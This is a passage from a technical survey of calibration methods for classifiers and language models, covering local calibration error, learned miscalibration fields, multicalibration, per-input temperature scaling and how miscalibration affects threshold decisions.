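A tree creates regions with sharp edges. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2022), in *Local calibration*, instead give each input its own neighborhood, in which closer examples count more. To compute the local calibration error (LCE) at x, they take all labeled examples in the same confidence bin as x and give each a weight w that falls with its distance from x:

LCE(x) = |Σ w_i × (confidence_i − correct_i)| / Σ w_i,

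where correct_i is 1 if the predicted label was right and 0 otherwise. Distances between raw pixels mean little, so for images they measure distance between the features that another pretrained network computes.

In the running example, suppose that for an input of kind A, examples of kind B have a quarter of the weight of examples of kind A. The LCE is then (0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2)/1.25 = 0.12. It would be zero if both kinds had equal weight and 0.2 if B had no weight.

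A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weights fall. With a very large bandwidth, every example in the bin has equal weight, and the LCE becomes the ordinary gap between confidence and accuracy. With a very small one, only the nearest example counts, so the LCE is mostly noise. Luo and colleagues plotted the worst LCE in the data for many bandwidths and chose one between these extremes.

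They applied the measure to ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet. In its best-calibrated confidence bin, confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.0061, but the average LCE was 0.0411. Some of the gap between these two figures must be due to chance, because the LCE takes absolute values and has no correction for noise. But maps of the LCE showed it varied greatly across the feature space, which suggests the errors were at least partly systematic.

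The recalibration method LoRe replaces the confidence at x with the weighted accuracy of x's neighbors in the same confidence bin. Two inputs with the same original confidence can therefore receive different recalibrated confidences.

Luo and colleagues tested LoRe on four tasks, including predicting neighborhood crime rates and whether a defendant would commit another violent crime. For each task, they measured the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin of any group, such as a racial group. LoRe reduced this gap by 50 percent on average compared with no recalibration, and by 24 percent compared with the next best method that used the prediction alone. It did not require specifying the groups in advance. In the crime rate task, the gap fell from 0.588 to 0.351. This is still large, though the largest gap among small groups is also very noisy.

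The group results are more convincing than the improvement in the LCE itself. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that methods which recalibrate within bins and then measure error in the same bins are evaluated on the same quantity they were designed to reduce. The same concern applies when LoRe and the LCE use the same neighborhoods. The groups provide a separate check. The worst LCE was a fairly good guide to the worst group error, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.80, compared with −0.20 to 0.10 for the ECE.

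### Learning which inputs are similar

Features that help a network recognize objects need not show where a classifier is overconfident. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, therefore learn a measure of similarity from the residuals. They want to estimate the miscalibration field,

δ(x) = q(x) − f(x),

where f(x) and q(x) are the predicted and true probabilities of a yes-or-no event, such as the model's answer being correct. A negative value means that the model is overconfident at x, and a positive value means that it is underconfident. In the running example, the field is 0.2 for kind A and −0.2 for kind B.

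The estimate of δ(x) is a weighted average of the residuals of labeled examples near x. A small neural network maps each input to a point in a new space, and the distances between points determine which examples are near. The network is trained to maximize the average squared value of these estimates. If a neighborhood mixes overconfident and underconfident inputs, their residuals cancel and the estimate is close to zero, so training tends to separate them.

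This objective has a flaw, because the network could place every example far from all others, making each local average a single residual. In the running example, the average squared residual is 0.21, whereas separating A from B perfectly gives only 0.2² = 0.04. Training would therefore push the network to fit the noise.

To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar penalize the network when a point's effective number of neighbors, the sum of the weights of all examples around it, falls below 20. A field that consists of noise does not improve predictions for new examples, so they also use separate validation examples to choose the bandwidth and the strength of the penalty. They add the estimated field to the predictions for these examples and keep the settings that give the best Brier score.

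The first tests of the method used artificial data with a known field. In one test, 10,000 points formed three clusters, and the classifier was overconfident in one, underconfident in another and correct in the third. The classifier looked almost perfectly calibrated overall, but the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. The method had more trouble when the errors were small and changed sign quickly from place to place. In one such case, the settings it chose gave a correlation 0.56 lower than the best available settings gave.

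### Hidden errors in 12 language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then studied 12 language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All were base models, which have not been trained further to act as chatbots. Three of the four benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA) consist of multiple-choice questions, and the prediction was the model's confidence in its top answer. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model estimated the probability that people had preferred the first of two chatbot responses.

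For each of the 48 pairs of model and benchmark, they marked test inputs as overconfident if the estimated field was below −0.05 and underconfident if it was above 0.05. They then measured the calibration error in each region with a smoothed version of the ECE. In 18 pairs, the error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region contained 41 percent of the test inputs on average. In many other pairs, the difference was close to zero. When they used cutoffs between 0.01 and 0.15 instead of 0.05, the number of pairs with a difference of at least 0.06 ranged from 14 to 20.

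Could the method have produced these regions by chance? To check, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took six pairs that had shown moderate or high variation and randomly shuffled the labels used for training and validation. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times for each pair and kept the real labels for the final test. The table shows how far the error in the worse region exceeded the overall error:

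| Benchmark | Model | Real labels | Shuffled labels (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Ministral 3 14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF | Ministral 3 3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3 8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real labels gave a larger difference than the shuffled labels in every case. However, the shuffled labels gave a difference of 0.063 for Qwen3 8B, which is above the 0.06 threshold that defined the 18 pairs. Part of the difference in some of those pairs might therefore come from something other than hidden errors.

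One possible reason is that the method pools inputs with different predictions. After shuffling, an input with a prediction of 0.9 is no more likely than any other to have a positive label, so the model looks overconfident on inputs with high predictions and underconfident on those with low predictions. The method can then find regions defined mainly by the prediction. If the model really is overconfident at high predictions, such a region will have a larger error than average, but an ordinary reliability diagram would show that error too.

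Comparing corrections is a better test of whether the errors were hidden. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling use only the prediction, so they cannot fix errors that cancel among inputs with the same prediction. Both improved calibration overall, but their results within the regions were inconsistent, and they often worsened calibration on inputs that were already well calibrated. Correcting predictions with the estimated field reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without worsening it elsewhere. In the worst region, the advantage of this correction over isotonic regression was greatest when the field varied most.

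The local correction moves each prediction part of the way toward 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the field:

- if the field is positive, the new prediction is f + (1 − f) × tanh(α|δ|);
- if it is negative, the new prediction is f − f × tanh(α|δ|).

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1, so the result stays between 0 and 1. α sets the strength of the correction. Because α is the same for all inputs, the correction is approximate even when the field is exactly right. In the running example, α = 1.47 moves the prediction for kind B from 0.7 to its true probability of 0.5, but moves the prediction for kind A only to 0.79 instead of 0.9.

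In several model families, the estimated field varied more in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that models may improve unevenly as they grow, so that confidence becomes accurate on some kinds of input but not on others. The gap between the worst region's error and the overall error changed less regularly with model size. On HH-RLHF, it rose from 0.083 to 0.101 and 0.132 as Qwen3 grew from 1.7 to 4 and 8 billion parameters, but for the three Llama models, from smallest to largest, it was 0.011, 0.106 and 0.002. The study included no chatbots and no model above 14 billion parameters, so it is hard to say whether the trend extends to the models most people use.

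### What each method assumes about similarity

The four methods pool different inputs:

| Method | Inputs pooled | Basis for similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Error by variable | those with similar values of one variable | a person's choice |
| Grouping-loss estimator | those in the same prediction bin and tree region | a tree fitted to the labels |
| Local calibration error | those in the same confidence bin with similar features | features from a pretrained network |
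| Miscalibration field | those close together in a learned space | a network fitted to the residuals |

Learning similarity from the labels can reveal groups that nobody would have thought to check. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured distance in the learned space, the worst region had a larger error than the whole test set in 80 percent of the pairs, compared with 58 percent when they used the language models' own internal features. For Qwen3 8B on MMLU-Pro, the regions also cut across school subjects, so a check by subject would probably have missed much of the pattern. Learning similarity also increases the risk of fitting noise, so separate test data are essential. A fixed measure of similarity carries less of this risk but may pool inputs whose errors cancel.

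The errors a method can find depend on which answers it treats as similar. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, imagine a language model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80 percent of the time. All its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours, so they are perfectly predictable, yet the ECE is zero. Their test multiplies the residuals of two answers to different prompts, weights the product by how similar the answers are, and averages over all pairs. If all pairs count as equally similar, the positive and negative products cancel to zero. If only answers of the same type count as similar, the result is (0.8 × 0.2)² + (0.2 × 0.8)² = 0.0512. A measure of similarity unrelated to units of time would miss the problem.

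Errors in small groups are hard to detect even with the right measure. If a test set contains only ten inputs from a group with a true probability of 0.7, the standard error of the group's frequency is about 0.14, so an apparent error of 0.2 in the prediction could easily be due to chance. Small groups also add little to an average over the whole population. For Mistral-7B's answers about birth dates, Chen and colleagues estimated a lower bound on grouping loss of only 0.002, out of a total Brier score of 0.114, despite the very poor results for Indian and Chinese people. The people affected may have been too few to raise the average, or the tree may not have separated them from the rest.

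A lower bound near zero is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is right for individual inputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that their estimator can be used to reject a model with a high grouping loss, but that showing the loss is low would require an upper bound. Data with one label per input cannot provide a useful upper bound without assumptions about how true probabilities vary. For example, if every input had a fixed label unrelated to any visible pattern, no method in the table would find anything beyond chance.

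## Can a classifier be brought closer to calibration on individual inputs?

If a classifier's predictions for a group of inputs are off on average, shifting them all by the average error corrects the group's average. But each input belongs to many overlapping groups, so the shift can make another group's predictions worse. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) showed in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* how to correct a whole collection of groups together. They called the result multicalibration, or calibration within every group in the collection.

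One reason to require calibration within smaller groups is to prevent discrimination. Suppose few members of a community repay their loans, and a lender assigns every member the community's overall repayment rate. These predictions are calibrated for the community but too low for the members who are likely to repay. If those members can be identified from the data, requiring calibration within their group as well prevents the lender from assigning them the overall rate.

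To state the condition, take a group S and a predicted value v, and let the slice S_v contain the members of S that receive the prediction v. A classifier is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group S in the collection and every v,

|average of q(x) over S_v − v| ≤ α.

The definition ignores a share α of each group, because some slices are too small to check. Checking only the average of each whole group would be a much weaker test, because errors at different predicted values could cancel out.

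### Search, shift and repeat

The algorithm needs labeled examples and a list of groups, such as all groups that a combination of up to four features can describe.

1. Start with any predictions, for example 0.5 for every input or the output of an existing classifier.
2. For each group and each narrow range of predictions, take the slice of members whose predictions fall in that range. Skip very small slices.
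3. Compare the average prediction in the slice with the frequency of positives. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift every prediction in the slice by the difference, without going below 0 or above 1.
4. Stop when a full pass through the groups changes nothing.

In the running example, kinds A and B are equally common, their true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and the classifier gives both 0.7. Suppose the collection contains only two groups, kind A and the whole population.

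| | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Mean squared error in q(x) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| After checking kind A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| After checking the whole population | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |

At the start, the whole population passes, because 70 percent of the inputs are positive. Kind A fails, so its predictions move to 0.9. In the next round, only inputs of kind B still receive 0.7, and half of them are positive. The whole population now fails at that value, so the predictions for B move to 0.5, although B is not in the collection.

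The shifts cannot go on forever, each undoing another, because every shift reduces the mean squared error between the predictions and the true probabilities. Within a slice, this error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Shifting the whole slice by the average error removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If the slice makes up a share β of the population and its average error is δ, the population's mean squared error falls by βδ². In the example, each shift lowers it by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02.

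This error is at most 0.25 if all predictions start at 0.5, and it cannot fall below zero. If every slice the algorithm corrects holds at least 1 percent of the population and is off by at least 0.05, the algorithm makes at most 0.25/(0.01 × 0.05²) = 10,000 shifts. When frequencies are estimated from a sample, the steps are a little smaller, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of shifts still has a limit.

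The same argument shows that multicalibration for groups within one population need not reduce accuracy, since it lowers the squared error. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* shows that when the groups are separate populations and a single classifier has to minimize its worst loss across them, its calibration errors can remain unequal across the populations even at the optimum.

### What can still go wrong inside a group

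Multicalibration covers only the groups in the collection that are large enough to check, so it can miss differences within the smallest of them. Suppose another feature splits kind B into halves with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The corrected classifier, which predicts 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, still passes every check in the example, but it is off by 0.3 for every input of kind B. Adding a group based on the new feature would expose the error.

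A classifier calibrated on every group in a chosen collection can still be miscalibrated on groups outside it. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that for nearly any imperfect classifier, one can construct a group on which it fails, such as the inputs whose labels it gets wrong. Requiring calibration on that group would amount to requiring perfect predictions.

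Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that someone could identify from the features with limited computation. They imagine a forecast, made a year ahead, that gives each of ten winter days an 80 percent chance of rain in one city and 20 percent in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that the forecast gave the city's two sunny days a much higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

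### Passing a set of tests

Dwork, Kim and colleagues put the same aim in terms of tests in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021), and Kazantsev and colleagues adopt their view of calibration. A test is a yes-or-no question about a labeled input. It is applied to two streams of labeled inputs, one with the real labels and one with labels drawn at random using the probability f(x) that the classifier gives for each input. The classifier passes if the answer is yes about equally often in both streams.

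In the running example, the original classifier passes the test "Is the label positive?" because 70 percent of the labels are positive in both streams. It fails the test "Is the input of kind A, with a positive label?" because this is true of 45 percent of the real examples but only 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 percent of the simulated ones. Raising the prediction for A from 0.7 to 0.9 brings the simulated figure up to 45 percent.

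To pass tests based only on group membership and the label, a classifier must have the correct average prediction for each group. If the tests also use the prediction, as in "Is the input in S, with a prediction near 0.7 and a positive label?", passing them gives multicalibration. Passing every possible test would require f(x) = q(x) for practically every input. But if the labels were fixed and followed no visible pattern, a classifier that always output the overall frequency would pass every test that someone could devise without already knowing the labels.

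### The price of finer groups

With enough labels, one could skip the algorithm and estimate the frequency for every combination of features separately. Estimating a frequency near 0.7 to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence, takes about

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 320 labels.

Twenty yes-or-no features have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Making a separate estimate for each combination would take about 340 million labels, and more if some combinations are rare.

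Overlapping groups require far fewer labels, because each label counts toward many of them. Defining groups by the values of up to four of the 20 features gives 87,440 groups, and each input belongs to 6,195 of them. If the features are independent and evenly split, even the smallest groups contain a sixteenth of the population. By a standard bound, about 3,000 labels per group are enough to estimate all 87,440 frequencies to within 0.05 at once, with 95 percent confidence. This takes about 50,000 labels in total. Squaring the number of groups without making them smaller would less than double this total, because the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

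Calibration within groups is easier to achieve than calibration on each input because it is a weaker requirement. A group that fixes the values of four of the 20 binary features can still contain 65,536 combinations of the other 16, each possibly with its own true probability.

These 50,000 labels also cover only the average of each whole group. Multicalibration needs more, because it must hold in every slice, and the slices change as the predictions do. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, apart from logarithmic factors, reaching a calibration error of ε takes about 1/ε² labels for ordinary calibration and about 1/ε³ for multicalibration. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many labels for ordinary calibration and 1,000 times as many for multicalibration. Ordinary calibration needs fewer labels because a classifier can always output the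 overall frequency, which is easy to estimate.

The proof that multicalibration needs more labels uses a problem with roughly 1/ε possible inputs, whose true probabilities rise from one input to the next. A fairly small collection of groups ensures that any multicalibrated classifier is close to q(x) on average. Estimating each of the 1/ε probabilities to within about ε takes 1/ε² labels, or 1/ε³ in total. In this problem, multicalibration comes close to instance-level calibration and needs about as many labels. With other collections of groups, a multicalibrated classifier can fail to capture large differences between inputs.

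Multicalibration can also require a lot of computation. The original algorithm checks the groups one by one, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under common cryptographic assumptions, every algorithm has a running time that grows at least as some power of that number on some collections of groups. When the collection has a convenient structure, a training procedure can search it without listing the groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives an algorithm of this kind that needs only about 1/ε³ labels. It also proves that measuring a given classifier's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated classifier.

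### Does ordinary training already do this?

If a classifier's predictions are miscalibrated for some group of inputs, correcting them lowers the loss. A large enough neural network could also represent the corrected classifier, so a network with the lowest possible loss should have no such group. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) formalizes this argument as a theorem. However, real training does not find the lowest possible loss, and the theorem does not identify the groups for which a particular network will be well calibrated.

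Hansen and colleagues tested the idea on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" in census data or comments that mention Muslims, and measured the calibration error in the worst group with a smoothed version of the ECE. They ran two multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times with different settings. The table shows some of the results for the original algorithm and for isotonic regression, which uses the prediction alone:

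| Data and classifier | Worst-group error before | After multicalibration | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey, neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Health survey, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

For simple neural networks on tabular data, multicalibration brought no significant improvement on the health survey and at most 0.01 on three other datasets. On a set of mortgage applications the improvement was between 0.03 and 0.07, although the paper's summary reports none for tabular data. Multicalibration helped classifiers that were badly calibrated to begin with, such as naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent. On images and text, the original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six cases. The largest reduction,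 from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a network trained to detect cancer in tissue images.

Isotonic regression cannot separate inputs with the same prediction, but it still did well because the error in the worst group includes any error that all groups share. If a classifier is overconfident everywhere, lowering its confidence everywhere helps every group. A drop in the worst-group error is therefore weak evidence that a method has corrected errors that cancel out on average. The results on product reviews are better evidence for multicalibration, because isotonic regression left most of the error there uncorrected.

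Small groups also limit the gains from multicalibration, because frequencies estimated from few labels are noisy. If a slice has 30 labels and a true frequency of 0.7, replacing its predictions with the observed frequency helps only if they were off by more than 0.08. With 320 labels, the threshold is about 0.03. Hansen and colleagues estimated the room for improvement in already calibrated networks at only 0.02 to 0.03. They excluded groups smaller than 0.5 percent of the data, but in a dataset of 10,000 people, a group at that cutoff has only 50 members, and the algorithm then divides it into slices.

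Labels set aside for multicalibration are also unavailable for training. On the mortgage data, the worst-group error was lowest when 40 percent of the training data went to multicalibration. Accuracy was highest at 10 percent and about two percentage points lower at 40 percent. On the health survey, the original algorithm gave identical results whichever of six classifiers it started from, probably because its best setting used all the data for multicalibration and left none for training the classifier.

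### Multicalibration without a list of groups

Newer methods try to avoid both the list of groups and the repeated rounding into slices. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models, which together make over a million multicalibrated predictions per second. Users of the method specify the features that matter, such as age and country, but not the groups.

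MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. The trees take the chosen features and the classifier's current prediction as input, so a tree can isolate a slice such as "kind A with a prediction near 0.7" and correct it. These corrections change the predictions and therefore the slices, so the method starts another round with the new predictions as input. It stops when another round would raise the log-loss on separate validation data. If the first round would raise it, the method keeps the original classifier.

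Because the trees can split on the prediction, a tree can easily isolate a few inputs that have very low predictions and no positives, and push their probabilities toward zero. MCGrad prevents this risk by requiring the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) in each leaf to exceed a minimum, so a leaf needs more examples when its predictions are close to 0 or 1.

MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live comparisons. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter curve to the classifier's score. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, MCGrad improved log-loss for 88.7 percent and ECE for 86.0 percent.

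The log-loss figure is stronger evidence than the ECE figure, but some of the log-loss gain may come from removing ordinary calibration error, which a simpler method could have done. The comparison with Platt scaling is better evidence that the features themselves helped. None of these figures measures how close the predictions came to q(x) for individual inputs.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) explains why this procedure produces multicalibration by analyzing a general version that minimizes squared error. Suppose the functions available in each round can correct the predictions for any one slice, meaning one group within one range of predictions. The procedure can then stop only when no such correction would lower the loss by much, so no slice can be far from calibrated. The predictions need rounding only once, at the end. Without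 rounding, the guarantee fails because tiny differences between predictions can put nearly every input in its own slice.

More flexible functions can correct more and finer groups, but they also need more labels to avoid fitting chance patterns. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon do not claim that their procedure needs fewer labels than older ones.

### A temperature for each input

Temperature scaling uses one temperature for all inputs, so it either lowers the confidence of every prediction or raises it. If a classifier is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, a separate temperature for each input could in principle correct both errors. With only one label per input, though, a method cannot fit each temperature separately and must use a rule to choose them.

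Kazantsev and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose a temperature for each input. They first build prediction sets with, say, 95 percent average coverage. For a new input, they find the temperature at which the predicted probabilities of the labels in its set add up to 0.95. Lowering the temperature moves probability toward the labels the classifier already favors, so the sum changes in only one direction and a simple search can find the right temperature.

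Suppose an image has predicted probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and its prediction set contains cat and dog. Their probabilities add up to 0.9, below the target of 0.95. A temperature of about 0.70 changes the prediction to roughly (0.815, 0.135, 0.05), which brings the sum for cat and dog to 0.95. An image with a different set would get a different temperature. The order of the labels never changes, so the accuracy stays the same.

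In the version behind the main results, a label enters the set if its predicted probability exceeds a fixed cutoff, so two images with the same predicted vector get the same set and the same temperature. The method is more flexible than ordinary temperature scaling, but it still depends only on the prediction and cannot separate kinds A and B. A cutoff that depends on the input could separate them, as could MCGrad's trees or a correction from a learned miscalibration field. With either kind of cutoff, the coverage guarantee holds only on average.

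Kazantsev and colleagues compared recalibration methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and iNaturalist, which has photographs of 10,000 species. They fitted each method on a fifth of the validation images and tested it on the rest. One competitor, adaptive temperature scaling, learns from the held-out data how to choose a temperature for each input. (The Brier scores are sums over all classes.)

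| Method | CIFAR-100: ECE | Brier score | Log-loss | iNaturalist: ECE | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.142 | 0.418 | 1.29 | 0.497 | 0.615 | 2.04 |
| One temperature | 0.029 | 0.382 | 1.04 | 0.132 | 0.357 | 1.29 |
| Temperature from conformal sets | 0.043 | 0.382 | 1.04 | 0.075 | 0.327 | 1.38 |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | 0.150 | 0.448 | 2.37 | 0.115 | 0.360 | 2.24 |

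On CIFAR-100, choosing temperatures from conformal sets was no better than using one temperature for all images. On iNaturalist, it gave a better ECE and Brier score but a worse log-loss. The single-temperature results on iNaturalist varied widely between random splits of the data, so their averages are rough. On CIFAR-100, adaptive temperature scaling was worse on all three measures than no recalibration, which looks like overfitting.

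*CalArena*, the May 2026 benchmark by Berta and colleagues, shows the same danger on a larger scale. Matrix scaling and the related Dirichlet calibration fit k(k + 1) parameters for k classes, or 10,100 for CIFAR-100. On average, neither did much better than temperature scaling, which has one parameter. The best multiclass method was also a form of matrix scaling, but with stronger safeguards against overfitting, so flexibility was not the whole problem. On the image datasets, this method beat about 95 percent of competing methods.

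Gradient-boosted trees, the tool behind MCGrad, generally did worse than methods designed for recalibration. They improved when Berta and colleagues kept the trees shallow and required the corrected probabilities to preserve the order of the original ones. But every method in the benchmark received only the predicted probabilities, so the trees had no features for distinguishing kind A from kind B. None of the methods set a separate temperature for each input. The benchmark therefore shows how easily a flexible correction overfits, but doesn't measure how much a correction could gain from using the input itself.

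## When do errors on individual inputs change a decision?

An error in a predicted probability changes a yes-or-no decision only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of a threshold, which depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a biopsy. A needless biopsy costs a, and a missed cancer costs b. If the true probability of cancer is q, ordering the biopsy has an expected cost of (1 − q)a and skipping it has an expected cost of qb. The biopsy is the better choice when

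q ≥ a / (a + b).

If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold for doing a biopsy is a 0.1 probability of cancer. Patients with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 should then both have the biopsy, so a model that gives both 0.55 doesn't change either decision.

If we scale the losses so that a + b = 1, the loss from a needless action equals the threshold t, and the average gain from acting instead of not acting is q − t.

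### The best rule that uses only the prediction

A rule that uses only the prediction must treat all inputs with the same prediction alike. Acting on all of them gains c − t on average, where c is the frequency of positives among them and t is the decision threshold, so the best such rule acts when c is at least t. If the classifier is calibrated, c equals the prediction, and the user can compare the prediction with the threshold. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove this for binary decisions in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. The result holds for every threshold, so one calibrated classifier can serve users who weigh false positives and false negatives differently.

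The same is true with more classes and more actions, but multi-class calibration is hard to achieve. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cautious user can also rely on a weaker condition called decision calibration, which requires predictions to be right on average among all inputs where they lead to the same action. Suppose the threshold for acting is 0.6, half the inputs receive 0.7 and half receive 0.8, but the true frequencies are 0.5 and 1. Both predictions are above the threshold, and their average of 0.75 is correct, so the condition holds. Acting on the first half is a mistake, but a user who knows only that the condition holds cannot tell. Acting on every input gains 0.15 on average in any population that meets the condition, and no other rule can guarantee more.

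A rule that also uses the input can do better, because it can treat inputs with the same prediction differently. In the running example, the classifier gives 0.7 to both A (true probability 0.9) and B (0.5), so with a threshold of 0.6 the decision is to act on both. This is right for A but loses 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 on each input of kind B, or 0.05 on average over the population. With a threshold of 0.4, acting on both is right, so the errors cause no loss.

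### Two sources of lost utility

A decision maker who relies on a classifier's predictions can lose utility compared with one who knows q(x). Perez-Lebel and colleagues split this loss into two parts. The calibration part is the loss that perfect recalibration would remove. The grouping part is the loss that remains because inputs with the same prediction have different true probabilities.

For inputs with prediction p, the calibration part is exactly |c − t| if p and c lie on opposite sides of the threshold t, and zero otherwise. A miscalibrated classifier can therefore lead to perfect decisions. The classifier that gives 0.95 to A and 0.55 to B has an ECE of 0.05, but at a threshold of 0.6 it recommends the right action for both kinds. The constant classifier has an ECE of zero but loses 0.05 at the same threshold.

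At a threshold of 0.52, the first of these classifiers would wrongly recommend acting on B. Recalibrating it or raising the threshold to 0.57 would fix this. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold works as well as recalibration whenever the frequency of positives never falls as the prediction rises. Neither remedy helps the constant classifier, because no threshold separates A from B.

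The grouping part depends on where the true probabilities lie relative to the threshold, so the grouping loss (their variance among inputs with the same prediction) does not determine it. It does give bounds. For a group with frequency c and grouping loss GL, the lost utility is at least

GL − V, where V = (1 − c)(c − t) if c ≥ t, and c(t − c) otherwise,

or zero if this is negative. It is at most

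½ (√(GL + (c − t)²) − |c − t|).

V is the largest variance possible without any loss. If the average is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, the decision is right for everyone as long as all true probabilities lie between 0.6 and 1. Their variance is largest when three quarters of the inputs are at 0.6 and one quarter are at 1, which gives V = 0.03. The grouping loss in the running example is 0.04, so some inputs must have true probabilities below 0.6, and the resulting loss is at least 0.01.

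| Threshold | Action based on 0.7 | Kind treated wrongly | Lower bound | Actual loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | act on both | none | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.6 | act on both | B | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| 0.7 | act on both | B | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | act on neither | A | 0 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Grouping loss harms decisions most when the calibrated prediction is close to the threshold. At 0.7, the prediction gives the user no reason to prefer acting or not acting, although the right choice is clear for each kind. The last row shows that decisions can be poor even when the lower bound is zero.

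### Recalibrate or retrain?

These formulas can help a user judge in advance whether a classifier needs recalibration, a more demanding correction or neither. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on hate-speech detection, where a platform weighs the harm of missing hate speech against the harm of removing legitimate posts. They used 6 pretrained language models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. They estimated the calibration part from 15 bins. They estimated the grouping part as the midpoint between the two bounds, using the decision-tree estimate of grouping loss from *Beyond Calibration*.

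They then applied nine corrections and measured the actual gain in utility. Five were recalibration methods that use only the prediction. The other four, which also use the model's internal features, were fine-tuning, two forms of stacking (training a new model on the features and the old prediction) and GLAR, which resembles multicalibration. GLAR replaces a prediction with the frequency of positives among inputs in the same prediction bin and the same region of a decision tree. The table shows how much of the variation in the gains (r²) the estimates explained, compared with standard measures such as the ECE and the Brier score.

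| Gain | Estimated lost utility | Standard measures |
|---|---|---|
| From isotonic regression | 0.88 | very low for calibration errors |
| From feature-based methods, beyond isotonic regression | about 0.5 | at most 0.1 |
| From fine-tuning, in total | 0.83 | at most 0.2 |

The standard measures give one number per model and dataset, but the gain varies with the threshold. This put them at a disadvantage and also makes them poor guides to a particular decision. The actual gains beyond recalibration tended to exceed the estimates, as expected, because the method detects only part of the grouping loss.

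Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the four other recalibration methods and was at least ten times faster, so more elaborate recalibration brought no benefit. Fine-tuning and stacking improved decisions further, but stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. GLAR took less computing time than fine-tuning and stacking but improved decisions less. Fine-tuning here refitted only the last layer of the network, so the results are little evidence of how long retraining a whole model would take or how much it would help. Three of the 14 datasets were combinations of others, so the evidence is somewhat less broad than the count suggests.

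### Knowing when to abstain

Some systems can decline to answer, usually when their confidence falls below a cutoff. This rule works well if the predicted label is most likely to be right on the inputs with the highest confidence.

The constant classifier in the running example cannot do this. It predicts "positive" with confidence 0.7 for every input, so if it has to answer half of them, it can only choose at random, and it will be right 70 percent of the time. Answering only inputs of kind A would raise this to 90 percent. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this difference of 0.2 the ranking error. Ranking error is one of several reasons real classifiers fall short of an ideal one, which answers all the inputs it would get right before any it would get wrong.

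Recalibration does little to reduce ranking error. A strictly increasing correction to the confidences leaves their order, and therefore the set of answered inputs, unchanged. Sorting confidences into bins can increase ranking error because it creates ties. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. For example, the prediction (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) has a higher confidence than (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), but a temperature of 0.5 changes the two confidences to about 0.51 and 0.63.

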